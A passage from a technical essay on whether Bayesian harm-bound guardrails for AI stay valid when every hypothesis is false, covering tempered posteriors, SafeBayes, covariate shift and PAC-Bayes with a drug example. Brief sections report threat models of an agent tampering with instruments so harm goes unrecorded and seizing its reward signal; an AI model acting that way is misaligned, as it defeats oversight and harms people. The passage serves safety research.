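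The bound can hold sooner than that. For a failure probability $\delta$ of 5%, the sequential bound requires an $\alpha$ below $5 \times 10^{-8}$. With $\alpha = 4 \times 10^{-8}$, the correct hypothesis is in the plausible set from the first patient onwards in at least 95% of histories, and in those histories the bound for carriers is always at least 50%. The bound for ordinary patients is too high at first. After about 1,900 patients, the four false hypotheses are out of the plausible set and the bound is exact for both groups.

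### A false class and missing data

Carriers might also be absent from the data, either because the drug's trials excluded them or because the guardrail blocks the drug for them, so their outcomes are never observed. The reaction rate in the data is then 1%. With only the four original hypotheses, the one that assumes a 1% rate is correct about every patient in the data, so no test of its forecasts on those patients could show that it is wrong. The bound falls to 1% after a few thousand patients, which is 50 times too low for carriers.

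If the class does contain the correct hypothesis, the bound for carriers is 50%, even though the posterior average for a carrier is barely above 1%. The correct hypothesis and the 1% hypothesis make identical predictions for ordinary patients, so the odds between them stay at 1 to 250,000 however many ordinary patients the system sees. Kleijn and van der Vaart describe this kind of tie, in which the posterior cannot separate hypotheses that differ only where no data fall. The correct hypothesis therefore keeps about four millionths of the posterior weight, which is enough to keep it in the plausible set and the bound at 50%.

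The table gives the bounds in a typical history after 10,000 patients, with $\alpha = 4 \times 10^{-8}$.

| Hypothesis class | Carriers in the data? | Bound for ordinary patients (true value 1%) | Bound for carriers (true value 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four false hypotheses | Yes | 2% | 2% |
| Four false hypotheses | No | 1% | 1% |
| Truth added | Yes | 1% | 50% |
| Truth added | No | 1% | 50% |

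The last row makes the method look slightly better than it is. A class broad enough to contain the correct hypothesis would probably also contain one under which 99% of carriers react. Without data on carriers, that hypothesis would stay in the set too, and the bound would be 99%. The guardrail would then be too cautious for lack of data, whereas using a class that lacks the correct hypothesis makes it too permissive.

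Research on covariate shift has found a similar contrast. The term refers to a change in the mix of cases between training and use, while the outcome depends on each case in the same way as before. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, studied models that learn from one population and make predictions for another. If the model is correct and has finitely many parameters, then under some technical conditions ordinary maximum likelihood on the training data is as good as any method can be, up to a constant factor. With $n$ training cases, its excess prediction loss in the new population is roughly

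$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(I_T\, I_S^{-1})}{n}$$

where the matrix $I_S$ measures how much the training cases reveal about each parameter, and $I_T$ measures how strongly predictions in the new population depend on it.

Suppose the model has one reaction rate for ordinary patients and another for carriers, and that carriers make up 1% of the training data but half the patients at a second hospital. The trace is then $0.5/0.99 + 0.5/0.01 \approx 50.5$, compared with 2 if the mix of patients had stayed the same. The system needs about 25 times as much data for the same accuracy, but its error still goes to zero. As carriers become rarer in the training data, the trace grows without limit. If there are none, $I_S$ has no inverse and the theorem does not apply.

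When the model is false, more data does not remove the error. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) explains that maximum likelihood then finds the model closest to the truth in KL divergence for the training population, which can differ drastically from the best model for the new population. Of the four constant rates, 2% is nearest to the truth by this measure at the first hospital, but 50% is nearest at the second, where the average rate is 25.5%.

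The standard correction weights each training case by how much more common such cases are in the new population. Ge and colleagues show that this works for false models as long as the weights are bounded. But the designer has to know the new mix of patients, and the training data must include carriers. A guardrail that judges individual patients would need a separate correction for carriers, and a designer who knew enough to make it could have included the variant in the hypotheses.

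### When a false class is harmless

Some errors have no effect on the bound. If all the hypotheses make the same mistake about something unrelated to harm, such as the distribution of blood types, the mistake multiplies every likelihood by the same factor and cancels out of the posterior odds. No hypothesis in the class then describes the data correctly, but the proof still works for the part that concerns harm.

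In other cases, the bound is valid by luck. It holds for an action whenever at least one hypothesis in the plausible set gives a probability of harm at least as high as the true one. This is why the bound holds for ordinary patients under the 2% hypothesis. Suppose the designer adds a false hypothesis to the original four, with a reaction rate of 2% for ordinary patients and 90% for carriers. It is wrong about both groups, but its KL divergence from the real process is 0.0082 per patient, compared with 0.0158 for the hypothesis that assumes 2% for everyone. The posterior therefore concentrates on it, and the bound exceeds the true probability of harm for every patient.

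This protection can disappear when the designer adds a hypothesis that is closer to the truth. Suppose the new hypothesis has a rate of 1% for ordinary patients and 30% for carriers. Its divergence is only 0.0009, so it fits the data much better than the cautious hypothesis does. With $\alpha$ at one in a million, the cautious hypothesis then drops out of the plausible set after about 1,900 patients on average. The bound for carriers falls from 90% to 30%, which is below the true 50%.

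This qualifies an argument that Bengio made in February 2024 about the errors of a neural network that approximates the posterior. Bengio considered missing hypotheses the serious danger, because they can lead to confidently wrong predictions about harm. Spurious extra hypotheses seemed less worrying, since the correct hypothesis would still be considered and the extra ones could only make the system more cautious. That is right if the class contains the true hypothesis, but otherwise an extra hypothesis can take weight from the one that was keeping the bound high.

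The missing hypotheses in that argument also differ from the gene variant. Bengio meant hypotheses that have high probability under the exact posterior but that the network gives too little weight. If a search procedure finds one, the difference between its exact posterior probability and the network's estimate is a training error, which further training can reduce. A hypothesis outside the class, such as the gene variant, has zero probability under the exact posterior, so a network that also gives it zero has made no error by this measure, and more computation does not help.

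### An experiment that contains the truth

The simulated game with ten levers is the only experiment in the 2024 paper, and its design excludes this kind of failure. In each of 10,000 episodes, the program draws a new hidden list, and every lever has a known list of the same kind. A lever's average reward is the number of positions where both lists have a 1, and individual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The explosion threshold is near the average reward of the best lever, so an agent that prefers high expected rewards tends to choose the dangerous levers. Each episode lasts at most 25 pulls.

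Bengio and colleagues compared guardrails based on their two bounds with one that uses the posterior average and a "cheating" one that uses the true probability of harm. With a low rejection threshold, the cheating guardrail allowed almost no explosions. With a threshold of 10%, explosions were common even though its risk estimates were exact, because small risks add up over an episode. For example, 25 pulls with a 10% risk each lead to an explosion in about 93% of episodes. A perfect harm bound would have the same problem, since limiting the risk of each action does not by itself limit the total risk.

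The posterior average also prevented explosions at low thresholds but allowed many at higher ones, and it generally earned less reward than the cheating guardrail. For middling values of $\alpha$, the sequential bound did about as well as the posterior average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes the reverse. The assumptions of the bound for independent data did not hold, because the agent's choices depend on earlier rewards and two different hidden lists can imply the same predictions. That bound was still about as cautious as the sequential bound with a small $\alpha$.

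The hypothesis class contains every possible hidden list, and the program draws the list with probabilities that match the prior weights. The hypotheses also describe the random variation of the rewards correctly, so the prior is right in every respect. Bengio describes these as toy settings in which exact Bayesian calculation is possible, and says the theoretical results assume "a sufficiently broad prior". The experiment measures how much caution reduces reward when that assumption holds. One could test what happens when it fails by making a lever's danger depend on something that no list describes, as the drug's danger depends on the variant.

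### Harm that nobody records

A hypothesis class can also describe the recorded data perfectly and still be wrong about harm. This can happen with the two hypotheses mentioned earlier, one about when harm *occurs* and one about when the instruments *record* it. If the recording fails, Bengio and colleagues expect the occurrence hypothesis to lose weight to the recording hypothesis, perhaps dramatically.

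Suppose reactions in carriers begin several days after treatment, and the hospital stops following patients once they go home. Half the carriers still have a reaction, but their files no longer show any. Under the occurrence hypothesis, the hospital records every reaction, so a carrier's file has a 50% chance of being clean. Under the recording hypothesis, which accounts for the end of follow-up, that chance is 100%. Each carrier halves the odds of the occurrence hypothesis. If the two hypotheses started with equal probability and $\alpha$ is one in a million, the occurrence hypothesis leaves the plausible set after 20 carriers, or about 2,000 patients, because $2^{20}$ is just over a million. Under the recording hypothesis, an unrecorded reaction does not count as harm, so the bound for carriers falls to zero.

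This case does not contradict the theorem, which requires the true hypothesis to generate the data. The occurrence hypothesis no longer does, although it is right about the medicine. The class lacks a hypothesis that is right about both the medicine and the files, namely that half the carriers have a reaction and the hospital does not record it. This hypothesis predicts the same files as the recording hypothesis, so the data would never change the odds between the two, and including it would keep the bound at 50% if $\alpha$ were small enough.

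Before any failure, a small enough $\alpha$ is likely to keep both hypotheses in the plausible set. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a guardrail could then block the first attempt to tamper with the instruments, if the occurrence hypothesis counts tampering as harm. This matters because an agent might seek out situations in which harm leaves no record. The guardrail would not help with a hospital that ends its follow-up to save money, since no action of the agent caused the failure.

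*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes the same ambiguity for reward. An agent that receives a large reward when people are satisfied may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. The agent then has a reason to take control of the reward signal, regardless of what happens to the people it was meant to please.

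The 2026 design from Bengio and colleagues at LawZero addresses part of the problem by treating most records as claims. The data would include as a fact that the hospital reported no reaction, but whether a reaction occurred would remain a separate, unobserved variable whose probability the system has to infer. This leaves room for hypotheses in which the report is wrong, like the missing third hypothesis above. The paper specifies what the conversion from raw records must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. Direct measurements still enter as facts, so handling a faulty instrument would require hypotheses that distinguish its reading from what happened. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a system might represent things internally that it cannot express in words, and questions about unrecorded harm would not reveal those.

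## Do tempered and generalized posteriors restore the guarantee?

When every hypothesis is false, Bayes' rule often rejects hypotheses faster than the data justify. The usual remedy is to slow it down by raising each likelihood to a power $\eta$, the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior weight:

$$P_\eta(i \mid z_{1:t}) = \frac{P(i)\,P_i(z_{1:t})^{\eta}}{\sum_j P(j)\,P_j(z_{1:t})^{\eta}}$$

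A rate of 1 gives ordinary Bayes, and a rate of 0 leaves the weights unchanged. Rates in between give a tempered posterior, also called a power or fractional posterior. In the pump example, a rate of 1/2 makes the ten runs with three alarms count as five runs. The weights of Sound, Worn and Cracked are then 0.43, 0.47 and 0.10, compared with 0.27, 0.63 and 0.09 under ordinary Bayes.

Tempering changes only the weights on the hypotheses. Each hypothesis still implies the same probability of harm, so if they all underestimate it, no learning rate can correct the error.

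### The posterior as a compromise

If one of the hypotheses is true, Bayes' rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, which leaves no room for an exponent. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016) justified the exponent without assuming a true hypothesis. As Jewson explains, their starting point is that the posterior solves an optimization problem. Of all the ways $q$ to distribute weight over the hypotheses, the tempered posterior is the one that minimises

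$$\eta \sum_i q(i)\,L_i + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, P)$$

where $L_i$ is the total log-loss of hypothesis $i$ on the data and $P$ is the prior. The first term penalises a poor fit and the second penalises departure from the prior. With a little algebra, the whole expression becomes the KL divergence from $q$ to the tempered posterior plus a constant, so it is smallest when the two are equal.

On this view, the learning rate $\eta$ sets how heavily fit to the data counts against departure from the prior, and someone has to choose it. The loss can also be something other than log-loss. The weights are then proportional to $P(i)\,e^{-\eta L_i}$, which statisticians call a generalized posterior or Gibbs posterior. For example, Jiang and Tanner used the number of misclassified cases as the loss in logistic regression, and Jewson reports that they proved this improves predictions when the model is false.

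The argument supports treating the weights as a reasonable compromise between the data and the prior, but that is not enough for a harm bound, whose guarantee depends on how often the weight of the right hypothesis falls too low.

### The harm bound with a tempered posterior

Bengio and colleagues consider only ordinary Bayes. What follows is an original extension of their sequential bound to other learning rates, which changes one step of their proof. The inverse of the tempered weight of hypothesis $i$ is

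$$W_t = \frac{1}{P_\eta(i \mid z_{1:t})} = \sum_j \frac{P(j)}{P(i)} \left(\frac{P_j(z_{1:t})}{P_i(z_{1:t})}\right)^{\eta}$$

A new observation $z$ multiplies each term by the $\eta$-th power of its likelihood ratio. $W_t$ is therefore a supermartingale if, for every rival $j$ and after every possible history,

$$E_0\left[\left(\frac{P_j(z)}{P_i(z)}\right)^{\eta}\right] \le 1$$

where $E_0$ is the average under the real process. The rest of the proof stays the same. If $\alpha < \delta P(i)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the bound is always at least as high as the probability of harm under $i$.

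If $i$ is true, the condition holds for every learning rate $\eta$ from 0 to 1, because the average likelihood ratio is at most 1 and, by Jensen's inequality, the average of its $\eta$-th power is at most the $\eta$-th power of its average. A designer whose class contains the truth can therefore temper the posterior and keep the same $\alpha$ and the same guarantee. However, false hypotheses then stay in the plausible set for about $1/\eta$ times as long. If the valve is worn and $\alpha$ is 0.004, the hypothesis Cracked drops out after about 108 runs with a learning rate of 1/2, compared with 54 without tempering.

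If every hypothesis is false, the same argument can protect the pseudo-true one. *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning* (van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues, 2015) calls the inequality in this case the central condition. Only a pseudo-true hypothesis can satisfy it, because by Jensen's inequality any hypothesis that does so has the smallest average log-loss in the class. A rate of 1 works if the class is correct or convex, and a lower rate often works for other classes. The paper also shows that, under mild assumptions, the condition holds exactly when no mixture of the hypotheses, formed from $\eta$-th powers of their probabilities, has a lower average log-loss than the best single hypothesis. This rules out the kind of hypercompression that made ordinary Bayes go wrong in the regression experiments with easy points.

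Dey, Martin and Williams (2024) give the closest published result in *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers*. Under the central condition, they construct a set that contains the best parameter value with a chosen probability, no matter when the analyst stops collecting data. They compare each candidate value with estimates fitted to earlier data, whereas the harm bound uses a prior-weighted mixture. They do not discuss harm. In one of their simulations, a scientist keeps collecting data until a test rejects the hypothesis they hope to refute. Ordinary confidence intervals then contain the best value less often than they should, but the new ones contain it with at least the chosen probability.

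### The four drug hypotheses

In the drug example, the four hypotheses assume a single reaction rate of 1%, 2%, 5% or 50% for everyone. The real rate is 50% for carriers of a gene variant and 1.49% on average, and the 2% hypothesis is pseudo-true. The 5% and 50% hypotheses satisfy the central condition at every learning rate up to 1. For the 1% hypothesis, the average to check is

$$0.0149 \times \left(\frac{0.01}{0.02}\right)^{\eta} + 0.9851 \times \left(\frac{0.99}{0.98}\right)^{\eta}$$

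This value is 1.0026 for ordinary Bayes and falls to 1 when the learning rate is reduced to about 0.092. At any lower rate, the condition holds for every rival. If $\alpha$ is one in a million, the chance that the 2% hypothesis ever leaves the plausible set at such a rate is at most one in 250,000, compared with about 28% for ordinary Bayes.

This fully restores the guarantee for the pseudo-true hypothesis, since the bound now almost certainly never falls below 2%. For a carrier, however, 2% is still 25 times too low. Tempering can raise the bound further only by delaying the rejection of the more pessimistic hypotheses:

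| Learning rate | 50% hypothesis leaves the plausible set after | 5% hypothesis leaves after | Typical bound after 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 20 patients | about 780 patients | 2% |
| 0.1 | about 210 patients | about 7,800 patients | 5% |
| 0.02 | about 1,040 patients | about 39,000 patients | 50% |

(A rate of 0.1 is slightly too high for the proof, although the 2% hypothesis still has only about a three-in-a-million chance of leaving the set.)

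With a rate of 0.02, 1,000 patients count as only 20. The bound is then 50%, which is right for carriers but also applies to everyone else, because no hypothesis distinguishes the two groups. A guardrail with a 5% threshold would block the drug for all patients, including the 99% whose risk is only 1%. After about 40 more patients, the 50% hypothesis would drop out and the guardrail would allow the drug for everyone, including carriers.

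Tempering also delays an exact bound when it turns out to be unnecessary. Suppose the class contains the correct hypothesis about the variant, with a prior weight of one in a million and $\alpha = 4 \times 10^{-8}$. Tempering with a rate of 0.09 makes the bound exact for both groups after about 21,000 patients, compared with 1,900 under ordinary Bayes. The delay doesn't benefit carriers, because their bound is at least 50% throughout under both methods, with the same guaranteed probability.

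### Ties

The permitted learning rate is so low in this example because the 1% and 2% hypotheses are nearly tied. For a close rival, the highest rate that satisfies the central condition is roughly

$$\eta \approx \frac{2\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-odds that the pseudo-true hypothesis gains per observation. The formula gives 0.09 for the drug and 0.13 for the pump with the leaking seal.

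If two hypotheses tie exactly, $\mu$ is zero and no positive rate works. In the fair coin example, each toss multiplies or divides the odds by $3^\eta$, and the average of $3^\eta$ and $3^{-\eta}$ exceeds 1 for every positive $\eta$. A rate of 0.1 makes each step of the random walk a tenth as large, so the posterior needs about a hundred times as many tosses to become as concentrated, but it still never settles on one hypothesis.

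### What slower learning repairs

Tempering can solve the problem that Grünwald and Langford discovered, in which the best classifier's weight tends to zero because there is always another bad classifier that has done well by chance. When the good classifier is wrong in 20% of cases and the bad ones in 30%, the central condition holds for learning rates $\eta$ up to about 0.39. At $\eta = 0.2$, the average $\eta$-th power of the likelihood ratio is at most 0.988 for every bad classifier, whatever error rate the hypothesis assigns to it. The expected combined odds of all the bad classifiers against the good one therefore shrink by at least 1.2% with every case, so the posterior weight ends up on the good classifier instead of moving endlessly from one bad classifier to another.

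Grünwald and van Ommen have an elegant explanation for this, which Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, summarise. Imagine replacing the probability that each hypothesis $i$ gives to an observation with

$$P_0(z)\left(\frac{P_i(z)}{P_{\text{best}}(z)}\right)^{\eta}$$

where $P_0$ is the real process and $P_{\text{best}}$ is the pseudo-true hypothesis. Under the central condition, these values sum to at most 1, so they define proper hypotheses once any remaining probability goes to an outcome that never occurs. The pseudo-true hypothesis becomes the real process itself, and ordinary Bayes on the new class gives exactly the tempered posterior on the old one. The tempered weights therefore behave as if the class contained the truth.

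Nobody can write down this new class because it includes the unknown real process. The guardrail must still take its harm probabilities from the old hypotheses, which are as wrong as before.

Tempering can also correct the width of a posterior. In the earlier example, where the model assumes a standard deviation of 1 but the real one is 2, the 95% credible interval covered the true value only 67% of the time. With learning rate $\eta$, the posterior variance is $1/(n\eta V)$, and the estimate's real sampling variance is $J/(nV^2)$. Setting $\eta = V/J$, which is 1/4 here, makes the two variances equal and restores the coverage to 95%.

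The same ratio appears in the central condition. For a rival at a small distance $d$ from the pseudo-true value, the average in the condition is approximately

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\eta V d^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 J d^2$$

which is at most 1 if $\eta \le V/J$. For a single parameter, the highest rate that protects the pseudo-true value against nearby rivals is therefore also the rate that gives the posterior the right width.

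With several parameters, one learning rate generally can't correct the width of every interval, as Jewson points out. Suppose the model assumes a standard deviation of 1 for each of two instruments, but the true values are 2 and 0.5. The first instrument needs a learning rate of 1/4 and the second needs 4. If both use 1/4, the second instrument's interval is four times too wide.

Tempering barely improves forecasts of individual measurements. After 100 measurements, the model's forecast for the next one has a standard deviation of 1.005 around the estimated mean. A rate of 1/4 raises this to 1.02, but the true value is 2. Almost all of the predicted variation comes from the model's assumed noise level, which tempering doesn't change. With more data, the ordinary and tempered forecasts become practically identical.

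White, Bandy and Portone (2025), in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, make a similar criticism of generalized posteriors as a whole. These posteriors still narrow as data accumulate, so they too can give poor forecasts with great confidence. White and colleagues instead choose the weights by how well the *averaged* forecast fits the data. This favors a spread of hypotheses if the spread predicts better than any single one. In their simulations of contaminants moving through porous ground, this method gave more realistic uncertainty. In the drug example, the best such average would be a 1.49% reaction rate for everyone, which again does not help carriers.

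### Choosing the learning rate

A designer can't calculate the highest permitted rate without knowing the real process, so several methods estimate a suitable one from the data. SafeBayes, which Grünwald and van Ommen used in their regression experiments, works as follows:

1. List some candidate rates. They used 25, from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each rate, go through the data in order. Before each observation, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier ones.
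3. Calculate each hypothesis's log-loss on the new observation and average these losses using the posterior weights.
4. Add up the averages over all observations, and choose the rate with the smallest total.

An ordinary Bayesian would average the forecasts and then calculate the loss of the result, whereas SafeBayes averages the losses of the separate forecasts. If two hypotheses with equal weight give heads a probability of 1/4 and 3/4, their averaged forecast is 1/2 and has a log-loss of 0.69, but the average of their separate losses is 0.84. The two figures are close only if most of the weight is on hypotheses that agree about the observation. SafeBayes therefore penalises a posterior that predicts well only by mixing hypotheses that disagree. Grünwald and van Ommen report that in their experiments the ordinary criterion tends to choose a rate near 1, which does not improve the predictions.

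In the experiment with easy points, SafeBayes consistently chose learning rates below 1 and quickly found the right number of inputs. It needed about twice as much data as in the control experiment, which is reasonable because half the points carry almost no information. Increasing the number of available inputs from 50 to 100 hardly affected it. When the model was correct, SafeBayes was usually slightly worse than ordinary Bayes.

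Grünwald proved in 2012 that a version of SafeBayes converges on the pseudo-true hypothesis. The theorem requires enough prior weight near that hypothesis and a fixed limit on the ratio between the probabilities that any two hypotheses give the same observation. The second condition excludes ordinary regression with normal errors. The theorem also applies to the average of all the posteriors computed so far rather than the latest one, though Grünwald and van Ommen suspect a better proof could remove this restriction.

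The four drug hypotheses meet the theorem's conditions, so SafeBayes would converge on the 2% hypothesis. It would probably also choose a learning rate near 1, because it selects the rate by average predictive loss. Keeping weight on the 50% hypothesis adds 0.61 times that weight to the log-loss per patient. Over 1,000 patients, the total excess loss is roughly 1 for ordinary Bayes and 7 for a learning rate of 0.09. Selecting the rate this way does not favor keeping a pessimistic hypothesis to protect a few carriers.

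Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with three other methods. Holmes and Walker choose the rate that makes the expected change from prior to posterior equal to what ordinary Bayes would give if the pseudo-true hypothesis were true. Lyddon and colleagues choose the rate that matches the spread of the posterior to that of estimates from randomly reweighted data. Syring and Martin target coverage directly. They draw new datasets at random from the original one, calculate a credible interval for each, and choose the rate at which about 95% of the intervals contain the original estimate.

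The table shows how much the choice of target matters in the measurement example. The calculation uses 100 measurements and a prior centred on the right value with a standard deviation of 10.

| Method | Learning rate | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | 1 | 67% |
| Holmes and Walker | about 0.99 | 68% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | about 0.25 | about 95% |
| Syring and Martin | about 0.25 | about 95% |

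SafeBayes chooses a learning rate of 1 because the posterior mean is almost the same at every rate, so a wider posterior only adds to the loss. It was designed to make the posterior concentrate in the right place, and here the posterior already does. In Wu and Martin's regression simulations, Syring and Martin's method most reliably achieved the intended coverage across sample sizes and degrees of misspecification. All four methods did well in some of Wu and Martin's examples, but in others the model was too misspecified for any of them to correct.

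The proof of the tempered harm bound also requires a fixed learning rate, and a rate that depends on the same data can break the supermartingale property. Dey and colleagues, who choose the rate with a method like Syring and Martin's, have the same difficulty. Coverage holds up in their simulations, but they have not proved that it always does. A designer could keep the rate fixed by choosing it on one batch of data and starting the guardrail on the next, but the guarantee would still require the chosen rate to satisfy the central condition.

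### Learning rates that fall as data accumulate

With any fixed rate, the 50% hypothesis eventually drops out of the plausible set. To keep it there indefinitely, the designer would have to lower the rate to about $20/n$ as the number of patients $n$ grows, so that the data never count as more than about 20 patients.

The coarsened posterior of Miller and Dunson behaves much like this. Ordinary Bayes weights each hypothesis by the probability that it would generate the exact data observed, whereas the coarsened posterior uses the probability that it would generate data *close* to them. In a simple version, the analyst measures closeness by KL divergence and expresses uncertainty about how much discrepancy to tolerate with an exponential distribution of mean $1/a$. The probability that a discrepancy $D$ is within the tolerance is then $e^{-aD}$. When $D$ is the divergence from the observed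 frequencies to the hypothesis, this probability is proportional to the likelihood raised to the power $a/n$. For large $n$, the coarsened posterior is thus approximately a tempered posterior in which all the data together count as $a$ observations.

With $a = 20$ and $\alpha$ at one in a million, all four drug hypotheses would typically remain in the plausible set however many patients the hospital treats, so the bound would stay at 50% for everyone. This protects carriers only because the class includes a 50% hypothesis. If the real rate for carriers were 80%, even these cautious settings would give too low a bound. The system also never learns that the drug is safe for most people.

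Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, worked out how fast the rate can fall before the usual large-sample theory fails. Their theorems cover smooth models with finitely many parameters, including misspecified ones, and allow the rate to depend on the data in any way. They show that the posterior still narrows to a normal distribution around the maximum-likelihood estimate if and only if the rate falls more slowly than $1/n$. For the posterior mean to be as accurate as that estimate, the rate must fall more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$. The rate of $20/n$ in the drug example is proportional to $1/n$, so it falls just fast enough to stop the posterior from concentrating.

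Some automatic methods choose rates this low. In a linear regression experiment, Ray and colleagues left one relevant input out of the model. As the data increased, the rate chosen by SafeBayes settled near a constant, but the rate chosen by Bayesian cross-validation fell roughly as $1/n$. Bayesian cross-validation scores the averaged forecast on held-out data. Its rate probably fell because omitting the input doubled the real noise variance while the model's variance stayed at the old value, so only a very wide posterior could make the forecasts vague enough. In other experiments, cross-validation sometimes chose an infinite rate, which puts all the posterior weight on the maximum-likelihood estimate.

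### Data from the system's own choices

*Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (Li and Luo, 2026) studies tempering in a system that chooses which data to collect. Bayesian optimization searches for the highest point of an unknown function by fitting a flexible model to the values measured so far and using it to decide where to measure next. It takes most of its measurements near the best point it has found, and a false model can become overconfident there. Tempering here amounts to assuming that the measurements are noisier than the model would otherwise imply.

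In an illustration with two peaks, both about 0.93 high, Li and Luo started three searches from the same five measurements. After ten steps, the search with a learning rate of 0.1 had found a peak, and its best noisy measurement was 0.97. The searches with rates of 0.5 and 1 had reached only 0.82.

Li and Luo also proved upper bounds on the system's total regret, which is the gap between the function's maximum and its value at each chosen point, summed over all steps. Tempering reduces the part of the bound that comes from noise, but another part does not shrink in the same way, so an extremely low rate is not always better. These results apply to a fixed rate. Li and Luo also propose an adaptive rate, which falls when prediction errors are larger than the model expects and returns towards 1 as the predictions improve, but they have not yet proved a regret bound for it.

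The extra uncertainty from tempering helps the search find evidence against a false model, because the search explores uncertain places. A guardrail would instead respond to that uncertainty by blocking actions that are dangerous under any of its plausible hypotheses. Tempering keeps more of these hypotheses in the plausible set, and if only the blocked actions could provide evidence against them, the guardrail never gets that evidence.

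### Losses that reduce the influence of outliers

Generalized posteriors can also use a loss that is less sensitive to outliers than log-loss. Jewson reviews many alternatives, including losses based on other measures of distance between the model and the data. Several still identify the true parameter if the model is correct, although they need somewhat more data. If the model is false, they generally converge on a value that differs from the pseudo-true one and depends less on unusual observations.

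This is useful when the outliers are measurement errors, but the rare events in a safety problem may be the harms themselves. Suppose the system in the drug example uses the squared difference between the predicted probability of a reaction and the outcome, which is 1 if a reaction occurs and 0 if not. This loss never exceeds 1. The average excess loss of each hypothesis is the square of its distance from the real average rate of 1.49%. The 1% hypothesis is off by 0.49 percentage points and the 2% hypothesis by 0.51, so the posterior now converges on the 1% hypothesis. With enough data, the bound for carriers falls from 2% to 1%, which is 50 times too low.

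The learning rate again has to be considered separately, because multiplying a loss by a constant changes how quickly the posterior reaches the best hypothesis, but not which hypothesis is best. With a rate of 1, the squared loss needs more than 10,000 patients to remove the 5% hypothesis from the plausible set, compared with about 780 for log-loss. Jewson stresses that the optimization argument doesn't ensure that the resulting uncertainty is meaningful until someone calibrates the learning rate.

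A designer could instead choose a loss that gives severe reactions more weight. If each reaction counted 66 times as much as a patient without one, the constant rate that minimizes log-loss would be about 50%. The bound would be right for carriers but far too high for everyone else. The designer would also need to know the carriers' risk already to choose 66 as the weight.

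## Which guarantees need no true hypothesis?

Several well-known guarantees hold even if every hypothesis in the class is false. Each replaces realizability with another assumption, and most apply to an average over many predictions, whereas a guardrail has to evaluate one action in one context. In the drug example, each of the four hypotheses uses a single reaction rate for all patients (1%, 2%, 5% or 50%), but the real rate is 50% for the one patient in a hundred who carries a gene variant and 1% for the rest.

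### Log-loss close to that of the best hypothesis

The log-loss bound mentioned earlier assumes the least of these guarantees. On every data sequence, the total log-loss of the mixture of all the hypotheses exceeds that of hypothesis $i$ by at most $\ln(1/P(i))$, where $P(i)$ is the prior weight of $i$. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) calls this excess loss "regret". As *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) points out, the bound depends on the hypothesis but not on the length of the sequence.

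The mixture's total log-loss can exceed that of a hypothesis with a prior weight of one in a million by at most 13.8 nats (the unit of log-loss with natural logarithms). This is negligible when spread over 10,000 forecasts, but the whole excess can come from a single forecast. Suppose the hypothesis gives a disaster probability 1 if an action is taken, the mixture gives it a probability of one in a million, and the disaster happens. The hypothesis has zero loss on that forecast and the mixture loses 13.8 nats, the most the guarantee allows. A guardrail that relied on the mixture's forecast would have approved the action. The hypothesis then has all the posterior weight, so the system would not repeat the mistake, but this correction comes only after the disaster.

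The mixture can do even worse on a single forecast if the hypothesis has predicted less well than the mixture so far. From any point on, the mixture's further regret is at most the logarithm of 1 over the hypothesis's *current* weight. If that weight has dropped to one in a billion, the mixture can give the disaster a probability of one in a billion.

Regret also compares the system only with hypotheses in the class. With four drug hypotheses of equal prior weight, the mixture's total log loss never exceeds that of the best one by more than $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$ nats. But over 10,000 patients, the total log loss of the 2% hypothesis itself is on average about 158 nats higher than that of the correct hypothesis. The regret bound does not limit that gap, because the correct hypothesis is not in the class.

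In a class with a continuous parameter, regret typically grows with the logarithm of the number of observations, and misspecification adds little to it. Feder (2021), in *Sequential prediction under log-loss and misspecification*, studied measurements that the model assumes to be normal with an unknown mean. The smallest regret that a forecaster can guarantee is asymptotically the same whether or not the model is true, although the usual Bayesian forecasts do not achieve it. *Misspecified Universal Learning* (2026) has a similar result for Markov chains: with a standard prior, misspecification adds at most about half a nat per parameter in the long run. A chain of zeros and ones in which each digit depends only on the previous one has two parameters, so misspecification adds at most about one nat.

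### PAC-Bayes bounds

A designer usually cares less about log-loss than about a specific loss, such as whether a patient gets the drug and has a reaction. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC means "probably approximately correct") use the average loss on past cases to limit the expected loss on new ones. They apply when the system draws a decision rule at random from a set, with weights $\rho$ that may depend on the data.

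Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, start from a version by Olivier Catoni for losses between 0 and 1. Before seeing the data, the designer fixes prior weights $\nu$, a sample size $n$, a failure probability $\delta$ and a positive constant $\lambda$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every choice of $\rho$ then satisfies

$$R(\rho) \;\le\; \hat R(\rho) + \frac{\lambda}{8n} + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}$$

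where $R$ is the expected loss on a new case and $\hat R$ is the average loss on the data. The weights that minimise the right-hand side are those of a generalized posterior, as White and colleagues note.

Suppose 149 of 10,000 patients have had a reaction, and the hospital is considering the rule of giving the drug to everyone, which has a prior weight of 1/4. With $\delta = 5\%$ and the best $\lambda$, about 592, the bound is 1.49% plus 1.48%, or roughly 3.0%. The real average is 1.49%, so the bound holds even though all four hypotheses are false.

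The proof uses nearly the same tools as the sequential harm bound. For a single rule, with $\lambda' = \lambda/n$, it follows the quantity

$$\exp\Big(\lambda' \sum_{s=1}^{t} \big(\text{expected loss}_s - \text{actual loss}_s\big) - \frac{t\lambda'^2}{8}\Big)$$

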